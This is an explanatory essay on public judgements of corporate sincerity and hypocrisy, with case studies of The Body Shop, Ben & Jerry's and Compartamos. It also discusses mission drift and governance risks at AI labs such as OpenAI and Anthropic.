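Most people know far less about an AI company than the experts who read its policies and test reports to rate it, so their trust depends partly on guessing its motives. In experiments, consumers trust a company more if it took up responsibility before any scandal. But if its conduct then contradicts its words, people consider it more hypocritical than a company that makes the same claim after misbehaving.

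### How people judge a company's motives

In psychology, attribution theory deals with how people explain behaviour. Groza and colleagues quote two psychologists who wrote that people "care less about what others do than about why they do it". A donation pays for the same work whatever the motive, but customers may expect a company to keep giving when nobody is watching if they think it believes in the cause, and not if they think it wants publicity.

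Researchers measure these judgements by asking people how much they agree with statements. Groza and colleagues' questionnaire uses "Their owners and employees believe in this cause" for values, "They will get more customers by supporting this initiative" for strategy, and statements such as "They feel society in general expects it" for stakeholder pressure.

Some researchers add selfishness as a fourth motive, meaning that the company exploits the cause for its own benefit. This motive is hard to separate from the strategic one. Groza and colleagues classed a statement about wanting higher profits as strategic, but in a later experiment, *"When" Does It Pay to Be Good?* (2021), people who agreed with that statement tended to agree with the selfish statements rather than the other strategic ones, and the researchers dropped the statement.

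People also tend to discount one explanation when another seems convincing. If a company pays to clean up a river and nobody has accused it of anything, observers can plausibly conclude that it believes in the cause. They have less reason to think so if newspapers have just reported that it polluted the river, because the wish to save its reputation would explain the payment. *Consumer Response to Proactive and Reactive Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Contributions* (Siddique, 2022) gives the example of BP, whose charitable donations after its 2010 oil spill raised questions about its sincerity.

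### Giving before or after a scandal

In two experiments, Groza and colleagues had American students read one of their two articles about an invented food company, Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp. The first experiment had 115 students and the second had 271 others. In each, about half read the version with the unprompted donation, and the rest read the version in which the company had caused the problem.

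*"When" Does It Pay to Be Good?* describes a similar test on 260 adults with an average age of 43. In the test, an invented meat processor called Robinson Foods promised part of its profits to an environmental organisation. People in the late group first read that the government had fined the company for deliberately dumping wastewater into local streams.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the average rating for the company that acted before any scandal, and the second is for the company that acted afterwards. Higher numbers mean people saw more of that motive.

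| Motive | Groza and colleagues, 115 students | Groza and colleagues, 271 students | *"When" Does It Pay to Be Good?*, 260 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 4.78 / 3.10 | 5.19 / 2.91 | 5.06 / 4.26 |
| Strategy | 5.70 / 4.89 | 5.67 / 4.69 | 5.10 / 4.80 |
| Stakeholder pressure | 4.31 / 4.60 (not significant) | 4.75 / 5.08 | 4.82 / 5.20 |
| Selfishness | Not measured | Not measured | 5.55 / 5.85 |

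Acting early had its largest effect on values in all three experiments, though that effect was less than half as large among the adults as among the students. Its effect on perceived pressure was small, and in the first experiment it could have been due to chance.

People did not think the early company was selfless. The students rated strategy as a stronger motive than values even when nobody had accused the company of anything, and the adults rated selfishness above every other motive. In Groza and colleagues' data, students who saw a strategic motive liked the company slightly more, perhaps because they expect any business to look for customers.

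The students liked the early company more, by 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. About half of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how students rated the company's values and strategy, which suggests that perceived motives explain part of the preference. But the students rated the company and its motives in the same sitting, so disliking a company for polluting may also have led them to think worse of its reasons for giving money away.

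Siddique found the same preference among 185 people recruited online, who read about an invented maker of sports shoes. They rated the company's social responsibility 5.95 out of 7 if it had acted unprompted and 4.30 if it was making up for harm it had caused. Their willingness to buy its shoes was 5.66 in the first case and 4.40 in the second.

The size of the commitment mattered much less than its timing. Some participants were told that Robinson Foods had promised 10% of its annual profits for seven years, and others that it had promised 5%, the industry average, for one year. The larger promise raised people's opinion of the company by 0.45 points, compared with 1.37 points for acting early. The larger promise had no significant effect on how people rated any of the four motives, even though they noticed the company's greater effort.

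None of these experiments tests timing alone, because the late companies had all done harm and the early ones had not. Participants may have distrusted Mayetta and Robinson Foods for polluting rather than for being late. A fairer test would include a late company that had done no harm, such as a retailer that joins a climate campaign years after its competitors.

In these experiments, the companies that adopted responsibility early also never broke their commitments. The results may describe how people see an AI lab when it publishes its charter, but they are little evidence of how people see it after it breaks a pledge.

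### Who delivers the news

Groza and colleagues' second experiment also varied who published the story and where the project took place. Some students read the story as an article from the company's own website, and others as one from The New York Times. The project was either in the students' own state or in Malaysia, and its location made no significant difference to how they rated the company's motives.

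Students found the newspaper far more credible than the company, rating it 6.08 against 3.86, but the early company gained almost nothing from having the newspaper report its good works. Averaged over the two locations, its rating for values was 5.26 when it published the story itself and 5.12 when the newspaper did. The late company's rating was 2.64 on its own website and 3.15 in the newspaper.

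The students therefore seem to have been most suspicious when a company that had done harm also told them how it was putting things right. They also saw more stakeholder pressure in stories the company published itself, whether or not there had been a scandal.

Groza and colleagues advise companies to announce their unprompted good works themselves and to let outside sources report what they do in response to a scandal. This is sensible marketing advice, and it also shows how easily these ratings can change for reasons unrelated to a company's motives, since the project was the same whoever reported it.

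### Promises that come before the misconduct

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) came closer to testing timing alone. They studied how people judge a company whose statements about social responsibility conflict with its behaviour, and varied which came first. People considered the company more hypocritical if it stated its standards before the misconduct than if it stated them afterwards. The company misbehaved in both versions, so the misconduct itself cannot explain the difference.

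A likely explanation is that an early statement sets a standard, which the company then breaks. People can read a statement made after the misconduct as a promise to do better, and they don't yet know whether the company will keep it. Still, people saw more hypocrisy when a company's words and conduct conflicted, whichever came first, and Wagner and colleagues concluded that talking about responsibility can leave a company worse off.

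This result seems to contradict the finding that people prefer early responsibility because "proactive" means different things in the two kinds of experiment. Groza and colleagues' proactive company gave money and did nothing wrong, whereas Wagner and colleagues' made a claim and then acted against it. A company that commits itself early can be like the first for years and then suddenly become like the second by acting against its commitment.

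People can also consider a company hypocritical without thinking that it lied. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, distinguish judgements of hypocrisy that begin with deceptive practices from those that begin with merely inconsistent behaviour. This resembles the disagreement over whether greenwashing requires intent. A founder who answers a charge of hypocrisy by insisting that she meant every word is denying deceit, but her critics may have meant only that the company did not do what it said it would.

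Companies that speak first can reduce their risk of looking hypocritical. Wagner and colleagues found that this risk depends on how abstractly a company words its policy. If vaguer wording protects a company, managers have a reason to avoid specific promises that outsiders could check, and companies that commit to very little may look the least hypocritical.

Another experiment by Wagner and colleagues found that inoculation, which means preparing people for criticism before they hear it, reduced perceived hypocrisy whether the company's claims came before or after the misconduct. Anthropic's warning to investors that it might not achieve its purpose could have a similar effect, whatever the reason for including it.

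### Apologies and costly amends

A company that has already broken its word can apologise or spend money to put things right. Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company well known for its environmental activism, chose to spend money after journalists reported that it shared a supplier in Sri Lanka with fast-fashion brands. Neither the factory's manager nor its workers had noticed that Patagonia offered better conditions than the other brands. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, then committed the company to funding a daycare centre and a health and sanitation programme for the community.

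In *Is reactive corporate social responsibility such a bad idea?*, Baghi and Antonetti (2026) tell this story and then ask which kind of company benefits from such spending. In their three experiments, 300, 280 and 200 Italians read about misconduct by a clothing or outdoor brand. The brand was known either for social responsibility, in the form of environmental sustainability, or for the performance of its products, and it responded with either an apology or a costly programme to make amends. The second experiment used two real brands in an invented scandal, and the others used invented brands.

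Participants then rated the brand's benevolence, meaning how much it seemed to care about other people's welfare.

| Experiment | Responsibility brand: apology | Responsibility brand: costly amends | Performance brand: apology | Performance brand: costly amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sportswear brand | 2.68 | 4.76 | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| Real outdoor brands | 2.19 | 3.99 | 3.17 | 3.04 |
| Invented clothing brand | 2.50 | 3.86 | 3.07 | 2.99 |

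Costly amends greatly improved the image of the responsibility brands but not of the performance brands. With the real brands, willingness to forgive rose from 2.77 to 4.20 when the responsibility brand paid for amends instead of apologising, but only from 3.38 to 3.41 for the performance brand. In the third experiment, amends by the performance brand seemed to make people slightly more likely to criticise it to others.

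These results may help explain why the larger donation did so little for Robinson Foods, which had no reputation for responsibility. Spending more money is a costly signal, but observers seem to interpret it according to what they already believe about the company. They see a programme of amends as good character in one company and as damage control in another, even if it would help the same number of people. Baghi and Antonetti add that performance brands may still have good moral reasons to make amends.

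The participants were a narrow group. All three samples came from graduate students' personal networks, and at least four-fifths of each were under 35. The experiments also did not compare the programmes with direct compensation to the people harmed, which might have worked for both kinds of brand. A factory worker with polluted water may well prefer money to a new sustainability programme.

### When a good record helps and when it hurts

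Researchers disagree about whether a reputation for responsibility helps a company in a scandal. According to the insurance view, it limits the damage because years of good conduct make observers more likely to blame a mistake rather than bad character. Others argue that it can backfire, because people judge the company by the higher standard it set for itself.

Studies of share prices support both views. *The Relationship between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Companies that had done more for society at large lost less value when news of an action came out. Activities aimed at trading partners gave no such protection, perhaps because investors saw them as ordinary business.

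Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, studied American companies caught up in a scandal over backdating executives' stock options to days when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. The market reacted less harshly to companies with a good general reputation for social responsibility, but more harshly to those with a good reputation for corporate governance, the area the scandal concerned.

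The two views are compatible if people treat a good record as evidence that a company means well. After an accounting scandal, a company's gifts to hospitals are still some evidence of this, because the scandal doesn't show that the gifts were insincere. But a scandal over river pollution casts doubt on the company's whole record of caring for rivers. A safety failure at an AI lab founded on safety would likewise cast doubt on its whole safety record.

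However, investors may not share the public's moral judgement. If they expect a well-regarded company to receive a smaller fine or keep more of its customers, its shares will fall less, even when the investors themselves think no better of it.

Baghi and Antonetti found both effects in consumers. When the brands only apologised, people rated the responsibility brand as less benevolent than the performance brand, by 1.15, 0.98 and 0.57 points in the three experiments. They rated it as more benevolent, by 1.07, 0.95 and 0.87 points, when the brands paid for amends.

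The penalty for merely apologising was smallest in the third experiment, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That experiment was the one where an environmental brand made amends over workers' rights, so the smaller penalty fits the idea that failures in the same field do the most damage. But the brand and the story also differed from those in the other experiments, and Baghi and Antonetti did not set out to test this comparison.

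People also do not always stop buying from a company they judge more harshly. With the real brands, exposure damaged the responsibility brand's moral standing but did little to deter buyers. People who read only an apology thought the brand less benevolent than its competitor, yet they were, if anything, more willing to buy from it (2.93 against 2.35).

How people respond to a company's amends depends on how much it was to blame, as well as on the field in which it failed. Baghi and Antonetti describe earlier experiments in which people responded better to amends after an accident than after a deliberate wrong. Amends closely matched to the crisis helped a company that was itself a victim of events, but worked less well for one that could have prevented the harm, perhaps because the match reminded people of what it had done.

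This evidence suggests that a good record is most likely to protect a company when the failure is in another field and looks like an accident, and the company spends money to make amends. It is most likely to hurt when the company could have prevented a failure in the field it is known for and offers only an apology. The research does not show how these effects combine, so it cannot be used to predict how people will judge a mixed case, such as a preventable failure followed by generous amends.

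### Perceived sincerity and real sincerity

Mayetta Food and Beverage Corp. is fictional, so students who rated its values highly could not be right or wrong about its sincerity. Experiments of this kind can show what makes people trust a company, but not whether people are good at telling a sincere company from an insincere one.

Testing whether people judge companies' motives correctly would require companies whose real motives later became known, such as some tobacco companies. If researchers had asked television viewers at the time why Philip Morris gave to charity, they could later have checked the answers against the company's internal papers. No comparable set of papers exists for most companies, and the ratings in these experiments can't replace one.

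The experiments also involve choices with small stakes. Someone who misjudges a sports shoe company can buy another pair elsewhere. An employee deciding whether to stay, or a government deciding whether to regulate, has more to lose and may have better information. They may look harder at what a company did and care less about how it described its actions.

The delays in these studies are also short. Participants read about a promise and its breach within minutes, and in the Robinson Foods story the reports of pollution and the donation were only four weeks apart. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, dates from 2018. After that long, people may have forgotten a promise, or they may feel its breach more strongly because they based a career or an investment on it.

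Above all, participants in these experiments had little reason to doubt that the misconduct had happened. Baghi and Antonetti asked people to imagine reading about it in their favourite newspaper or another trusted source. Real accusations often come from a rival, a campaigner or a former employee, and the company denies them. A good reputation may then protect the company earlier, because people who think well of it may not believe the accusation.

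## What happened when The Body Shop and Ben and Jerry's came under scrutiny?

The Body Shop, a British cosmetics chain, and Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, were among the best-known ethical companies of the 1980s and 1990s. Many customers bought from them partly because they admired the founders. A journalist accused The Body Shop's founder of making false claims. Ben & Jerry's longest dispute has been over whether the companies that bought it kept a promise to protect its mission.

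### Anita Roddick's claims and Jon Entine's charges

Anita Roddick opened the first Body Shop in Brighton, England, in 1976. The chain grew to 2,000 stores in 50 countries while she campaigned against animal testing and for the rights of indigenous peoples, as Democracy Now! (2007) recalled after her death. The company told investors in its 1993 annual report that its success "proves that profits and principles can go hand in hand", a line Stevenson quotes in the New York Times report *Body Shop's Green Image Is Attacked*.

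Jon Entine, a former television news producer, spent about a year investigating these claims. His article "Shattered Image" appeared on 1 September 1994 in Business Ethics, a small magazine published in Minneapolis. In *A Social and Environmental Audit of The Body Shop* (1996), Entine argued that the company sold ordinary beauty products and that its "only real product is honesty". He wrote that Roddick used to have a sign in her office calling The Body Shop the most honest cosmetic company in the world.

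Some of Entine's best witnesses had helped build The Body Shop. Mark Constantine, a cosmetologist who had worked with Roddick from early on, and Janis Raven, a public relations expert, said the company had made up stories about where its products came from. One such story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Article Accuses Retailer of Ethical Lapses*, was that native Hawaiians had inspired a cocoa butter product. Entine also accused Roddick of taking the company's name, shop design and marketing ideas from someone else.

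He also wrote that the company had tried to sell mouldy eye gel, and he questioned its quality control and its use of synthetic ingredients in products with a natural image. He argued that it gave less to charity than people assumed, and that its much-advertised trade with poor communities supplied only a tiny part of what it sold.

Entine's most damaging charge, in Animal People's *Body Shop animal testing policy alleged "a sham"*, was that the company's animal testing policy was "a complete sham". He said that Constantine had insisted on the policy and that Roddick became interested only "when it made money". If he was right, one of the company's best-known principles began as a colleague's conviction, and Roddick, the founder, first valued it as a selling point.

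### Getting the article published

Entine first wrote his exposé for Vanity Fair, which had far more readers than Business Ethics. He told The Independent that The Body Shop stopped publication by threatening to seek an injunction in Britain, where libel law made it harder for a publisher to defend itself. Vanity Fair denied that the threat was the deciding factor, Stevenson reported. The threat was credible because The Body Shop had already won libel damages from the British broadcaster Channel Four. Business Ethics faced less legal risk because it had no British edition. According to Entine, the Vanity Fair piece was finally published in a book in 2004.

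The Body Shop started its defence before the article appeared. The Independent reported that it sent out a 32-page rebuttal and planned to question Entine's methods, including whether he had misled American regulators about who employed him. The company also hired Frank Mankiewicz of Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that had advised the cigarette makers in 1953. Holmes, who covered the affair for the public relations trade press, quotes Mankiewicz dismissing Entine as a "tabloid TV journalist".

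Respected allies also defended the company, including the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Ben Cohen, co-founder of Ben & Jerry's and a close friend of Roddick and her husband Gordon. Cohen sat on the advisory board of Business Ethics, which carried an interview with him in the same 1994 issue as the exposé. He resigned from the board within days, calling the article an "unbalanced questionable piece of journalism", according to The Independent.

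### Investors and customers

Franklin Research & Development, an American ethical investment company, had read an early draft. Down To Earth's *Dubious credentials* (1994) reported that in mid-July Franklin sold its 50,000 Body Shop shares and advised its clients to sell theirs. Franklin had not yet reached a conclusion about The Body Shop's overall social record, although a London newspaper ran the headline "US ethical fund turns against Body Shop".

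The Body Shop's shares fell by almost 10% on rumours of the article. On the day it came out, they rose 8p to 226p while the overall market was falling. The Independent took this as a sign that the company's pre-emptive attack had worked. The rumours may also have led investors to expect something worse than the article contained. A wiki page, Gnomon Chronicles' *Shattered Image (nonfiction)*, claims that the reports led to a temporary fall of 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the prices newspapers printed at the time.

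The company's sales kept growing the following year, though its American shops struggled against cheaper imitators. For ethical investors, the affair mainly raised doubts about choosing companies by their principles. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that such choices were very subjective, and some doubted that any company was totally ethical.

### Which charges held up

The Body Shop dismissed the article as "recycled rubbish" and "a mish-mash of defamatory and actionable falsehoods", but some of it was true. Another shop called The Body Shop had opened in Berkeley, California, in 1970, six years before Roddick's, and in 1987 her company paid its owners for the American rights to the name. The charge of invented product stories was also strong, because two named people who had worked with Roddick supported it.

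Entine was right that The Body Shop's trade with poor communities was small. That does not make it fake, and the company never claimed to buy everything this way. But its shops displayed the programme so prominently that customers could easily assume this was how the company normally did business.

"Sham" was too strong a word for The Body Shop's animal testing policy, which did restrict what the company could buy. At the time, it refused ingredients that a supplier had tested on animals for cosmetic purposes in the previous five years. But the policy allowed ingredients with older tests, which a customer who read "against animal testing" on a bottle would probably not have guessed.

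Marquette University's *The Body Shop Scandal*, a guide to sources on the affair, notes that a later independent review suggested Entine had inflated some of his claims. The review did not clear the company. So both the accusation and the denial were exaggerated, and readers in 1994 had few ways to tell how much of each to believe.

### Social audits and new owners

The Body Shop's *Values Report 1995*, published in January 1996, set out its record on the environment, animal protection and its treatment of people. The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, checked the social part, which drew on surveys of groups such as employees and franchisees. The company also let Kirk Hanson, who taught business ethics at Stanford University, evaluate it separately. He praised the company's commitment to its mission but faulted its hostile reaction to critics.

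Few large companies had opened themselves to this much inspection. Entine's article probably hastened the work but was not the only cause, because The Body Shop had been publishing environmental audits since 1992. Despite the audits, McSpotlight's 1998 leaflet *What's Wrong With The Body Shop?* used Entine's research to complain that most of the company's markets could not recycle its plastic bottles.

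In 2006 the French cosmetics group L'Oréal bought The Body Shop for £652 million. Many supporters were angry, because L'Oréal still used ingredients tested on animals. Anita Roddick replied that she could influence the new owner from inside. She died the following year. L'Oréal had promised that The Body Shop would stay independent, but five directors, including Gordon Roddick, resigned. Their replacements included L'Oréal's chief executive and the former head of its British business, according to ICMR's *The Body Shop*.

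L'Oréal sold The Body Shop to Natura, a Brazilian cosmetics company, in 2017, and Natura agreed to sell it to the investment firm Aurelius in 2023. The British business became insolvent within months, and a group led by the investor Mike Jatania bought it in September 2024. These troubles were mostly commercial, and nobody has shown that the 1994 exposure caused them.

### Rainforest Crunch and "all natural" ice cream

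Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1994 the company was giving 7.5% of its profits to social projects. One of its best-known flavours, Rainforest Crunch, contained Brazil nuts, and the company told customers on the packaging that buying the ice cream would help people who lived in the forest. Journalists repeated this claim. In *The world in their scoop*, Nadelson wrote that the flavour encouraged "the kindly capitalism that saves the rainforests".

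The forest cooperatives could not supply nearly enough nuts, so most came from ordinary commercial suppliers. The environmental writer Paul Hawken, whom Ben & Jerry's had asked to assess its social performance for 1994, questioned whether the packaging gave customers an accurate impression, and the company later dropped the claim. Cohen had attacked a magazine for examining his friends' company, but Ben & Jerry's paid for Hawken's assessment and published the results. The difference between the packaging and the actual source of the nuts shows how sincere founders can mislead people. They may well have hoped to buy from the cooperatives and kept the label when demand outgrew the supply.

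After the founders had sold Ben & Jerry's, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, found artificial ingredients in the company's "all natural" ice cream. According to CSPI, its director said that a brand with such an ethical image was "the kind of company whose label claims should be truthful". Ben & Jerry's agreed to drop the phrase "all natural" in 2010, eight years after the group complained.

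### Unilever's promise to protect the mission

In April 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's for $43.60 a share, in a deal that Unilever (2000) valued at $326 million. In a joint statement reported by Food Online (2000), Cohen and Greenfield said they would have preferred to stay independent. In return for the sale, Ben & Jerry's kept its own board to look after its social mission and brand integrity.

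Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes the board's powers from the viewpoint of those suing Unilever and its successor. Most directors were independent and chose their own successors, and Unilever could appoint only one. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the others asked it to in writing. Its chief counsel at the time said the board would last for ever and that Unilever could not simply wait for it to end.

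The arrangement seems to have worked for about two decades. According to the same memorandum, the board stopped a factory in Vermont from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. These decisions could cost Unilever money, but they didn't involve it in a political fight.

### The West Bank and the dispute over political speech

In May 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's values. Unilever at first replied that it had "always recognised the right of the brand and its independent Board" to make such decisions, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022). But on 29 June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the brand without the board's consent, which allowed sales to continue. The board sued within a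 week.

The two sides settled that December. Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority and agreed to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by its chair, Anuradha Mittal. It later agreed to pay $20 million for the benefit of Palestinian almond farmers. The ice cream remained on sale in the West Bank despite the board's decision.

Ben and Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024. The directors accused Unilever of stopping the company from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and criticizing Donald Trump, and later of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

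Greenfield left on 17 September 2025, after 47 years. By then his role was ceremonial. He said in a statement that the independence guaranteed in 2000 "was gone", according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026).

### The board under Magnum

In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. New rules limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, including time already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave at once. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

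The dispute is partly about what counts as removing a director. The former directors argue that a backdated term limit removes people just as a dismissal does, and that the merger agreement forbids this unless the board requests it. Unilever answers that the directors had become ineligible under lawful governance rules (BakeryAndSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). Cohen (2022) had given the court a copy of the agreement in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The agreement allows changes to the by-laws, which could be used to introduce a term limit.

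On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports his reason, that the board's powers "are limited and outlined exhaustively" and do not include suing on the company's behalf. He dismissed the claims mainly over who had the right to bring them, so his ruling does not settle whether Unilever censored the brand. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments that they say Unilever missed.

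In 2000, Food Online reported that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Castel's ruling concerned the independent directors in general, so both accounts may be accurate. If they are, the board could set the company's moral course, but very few people could enforce the agreement.

Within a week of the ruling, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). The three may be as outspoken as the people they replaced, but they owe their seats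 to the owner's new rules and have reason to wonder how long they would keep those seats in a serious conflict.

The company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, has also lost its funding and plans to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court helps it. In Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026), Magnum blames the trustees, saying that auditors found grants to organisations where trustees held senior positions. The foundation calls the audit a pretext and says it never received the full report, while Magnum says it shared a summary. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether Magnum found a real conflict of interest, wanted an excuse to cut funding, or both.

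Cohen says Magnum is destroying the brand by preventing it from criticising Trump, which Magnum denies in The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). The brand's spokesperson told Food Processing in September that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and promoted a flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism". These campaigns suggest there is no complete ban on criticism, but they do not show whether the owner blocked particular statements on Gaza.

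### Evidence, reputation and control

In both companies, the most useful evidence came from insiders. Customers could not know whether anyone in Hawaii had inspired a Body Shop lotion, or that Ben & Jerry's had left a statement about Gaza unpublished. Insiders knew, but they had their own grievances and interests. Magnum has made counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour and of directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a non-profit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that her lawyers call this character assassination. Even if Magnum's accusations were true, they would not show that it had respected the board's powers.

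Cohen and Nader were the most reluctant to believe Entine, even though they knew a lot about business and had spent years criticising other companies. They shared Roddick's ideals, which made the charges seem like an attack on a movement. Yet the magazine that published the charges belonged to the same movement, and its editors admitted to "mixed emotions". Caring about a cause can lead people to investigate its heroes as well as defend them.

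Roddick's reputation helped her company find defenders, but it also made the accusation newsworthy. Few editors would have given much space to invented stories about an unknown brand's foot lotion. The reputation of Ben & Jerry's founders is now a liability for the brand's owner, Magnum. When Cohen accuses Magnum of betraying the mission, newspapers report it and the company has to answer with a list of its campaigns.

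Public scrutiny changed conduct most clearly when it concerned a particular claim that the company could correct at modest cost. Ben & Jerry's changed its labels and The Body Shop submitted to audits, and neither had to give up its main business. The board's decision on the West Bank, however, threatened the sales and investor relations of Ben & Jerry's owner, Unilever, and public attention did not make Unilever carry it out.

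The contract with Unilever gave Ben & Jerry's guardians grounds to sue but not control of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is stronger in one respect, because it elects most of the directors who run the business. Lawyers have begun to ask whether the Ben & Jerry's arrangement was ever designed to last, according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026).

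Cohen and Greenfield are now exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum would have to agree, but Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand* reported in October 2026 that Magnum had told Reuters the brand "is not for sale". Cohen said he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

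## Why do organisations founded on a mission drift from it?

Ben & Jerry's lost much of its independence to its owners, but an organisation can also move away from its mission while its founders remain in charge. Most research on this concerns social enterprises, which pursue a social purpose by selling something. Researchers link the drift to dependence on funders, competition, growth, a preference for goals that are easy to measure, and policies that do not change conduct.

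### Which changes count as drift

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a mismatch that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and what they think it stands for. Outsiders may see the same change as both inauthentic, because it conflicts with the organisation's image, and responsive, because it suits changed circumstances. In the early 1980s, for example, critics thought an adult-themed film was wrong for Disney, although cinema audiences' tastes were changing. Disney then released such films under a separate name, Touchstone.

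Grimes and colleagues expect people to forgive a change more readily if leaders planned and announced it, because it then looks like an extension of the mission. They illustrate this with Google's moves from search into robotics and biotechnology, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the prediction. If they are right, a company that openly drops a promise may seem more authentic than one that breaks it by accident.

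Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in *Anchors Aweigh?* that researchers need a theory of "mission" before they can have one of "drift". The objection matters for AI labs because "benefiting humanity" could mean preventing a catastrophe or giving as many people as possible a useful tool. A lab that releases its models faster may be moving away from the first aim and towards the second.

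### Compartamos, a lender to the poor

Compartamos started in Mexico in 1990 as a non-profit that made tiny loans to poor women, mainly in rural areas. It received $4.3 million from development agencies and private Mexican sources. By 2000 it had 60,000 borrowers, and it set up a for-profit company with other investors to raise commercial money and grow faster. By the end of 2006 the company had 616,000 borrowers, according to figures quoted in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (Lewis, 2007), a critical commentary by the head of another microfinance organisation.

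The loans were expensive. In 2005 the company earned interest equal to about 86% of its average loan portfolio. Its return on equity averaged more than 53% a year after 2000. Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, called a return above 50% "more or less unheard-of in the banking world". The company kept over 80% of the profit to fund more lending, so borrowers' interest paid for much of its growth.

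On 20 April 2007 the owners sold about 30% of their shares on the stock market for $450 million. They had paid roughly $6 million for all of them. CGAP (2007), a development group that had given Compartamos grants, listed the owners before the sale, and Lewis quotes its figures for what they received:

| Owner | Stake before the sale | Received |
|---|---|---|
| The original non-profit | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
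| ACCION, an American microfinance organisation | 18.1% | About $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | Over $150 million, together with the other private investors |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | (included above) |

MFTransparency points out that the bank received nothing, because existing owners sold all the shares. About five-eighths of the money went to organisations that would spend it on development.

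In 2005 CGAP praised Compartamos for showing that a lender could serve the poor profitably and "also remain true to its mission". After the sale, CGAP asked whether the profits were defensible and whether aid money had enriched private investors. According to Salmon's summary, CGAP concluded that the profits had come at poor people's expense. But Compartamos was already charging high interest rates in 2005, so the sale mainly drew attention to what it had been doing for years.

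Compartamos's supporters said hundreds of thousands of people would have had to borrow on worse terms without it. Critics replied that it could have charged less and grown more slowly. Lewis asked why current borrowers should pay extra to attract capital for future ones. Both sides could appeal to the mission, because lending to more poor people and charging each of them less both help the poor. CGAP's *Are We Drifting Yet?* questions the popular assumption that a stock market listing pulls a microfinance lender away from its purpose.

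### Dependence on funders

An organisation that depends on outside funding has reason to do what its funders want. Grimes and colleagues predict that organisations are most likely to change the core of their business when they have either very little money of their own or a great deal. Those with little must satisfy their funders, while those with plenty can afford undisciplined experiments. Managers of organisations between these extremes have enough money to refuse outside demands but not enough to waste.

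Compartamos fits the second case better than the first. Its owners had put in little money, its profits were large, and the share sale raised no new capital, so funders can hardly have forced it to keep its rates so high. But its directors and managers had a personal interest in those profits. At the listing price, their stake before the sale was worth more than $350 million.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked this kind of interest. Their founders limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave employees and large technology suppliers a stake in future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can push a lab towards profit without winning a shareholder vote, because the lab needs their skills or their computers.

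The main evidence in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023. According to the chapter, the board reversed his dismissal after about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Some employees may have been protecting their shares, while others may have trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, but the threat worked regardless of their reasons.

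In an AI lab, this mechanism is easiest to see in funding contracts. OpenAI's 2024 investors could turn their investment into debt if the company did not adopt a more conventional structure. Employees' influence is harder to document, because managers who expect staff to oppose a plan may drop it before outsiders hear of it.

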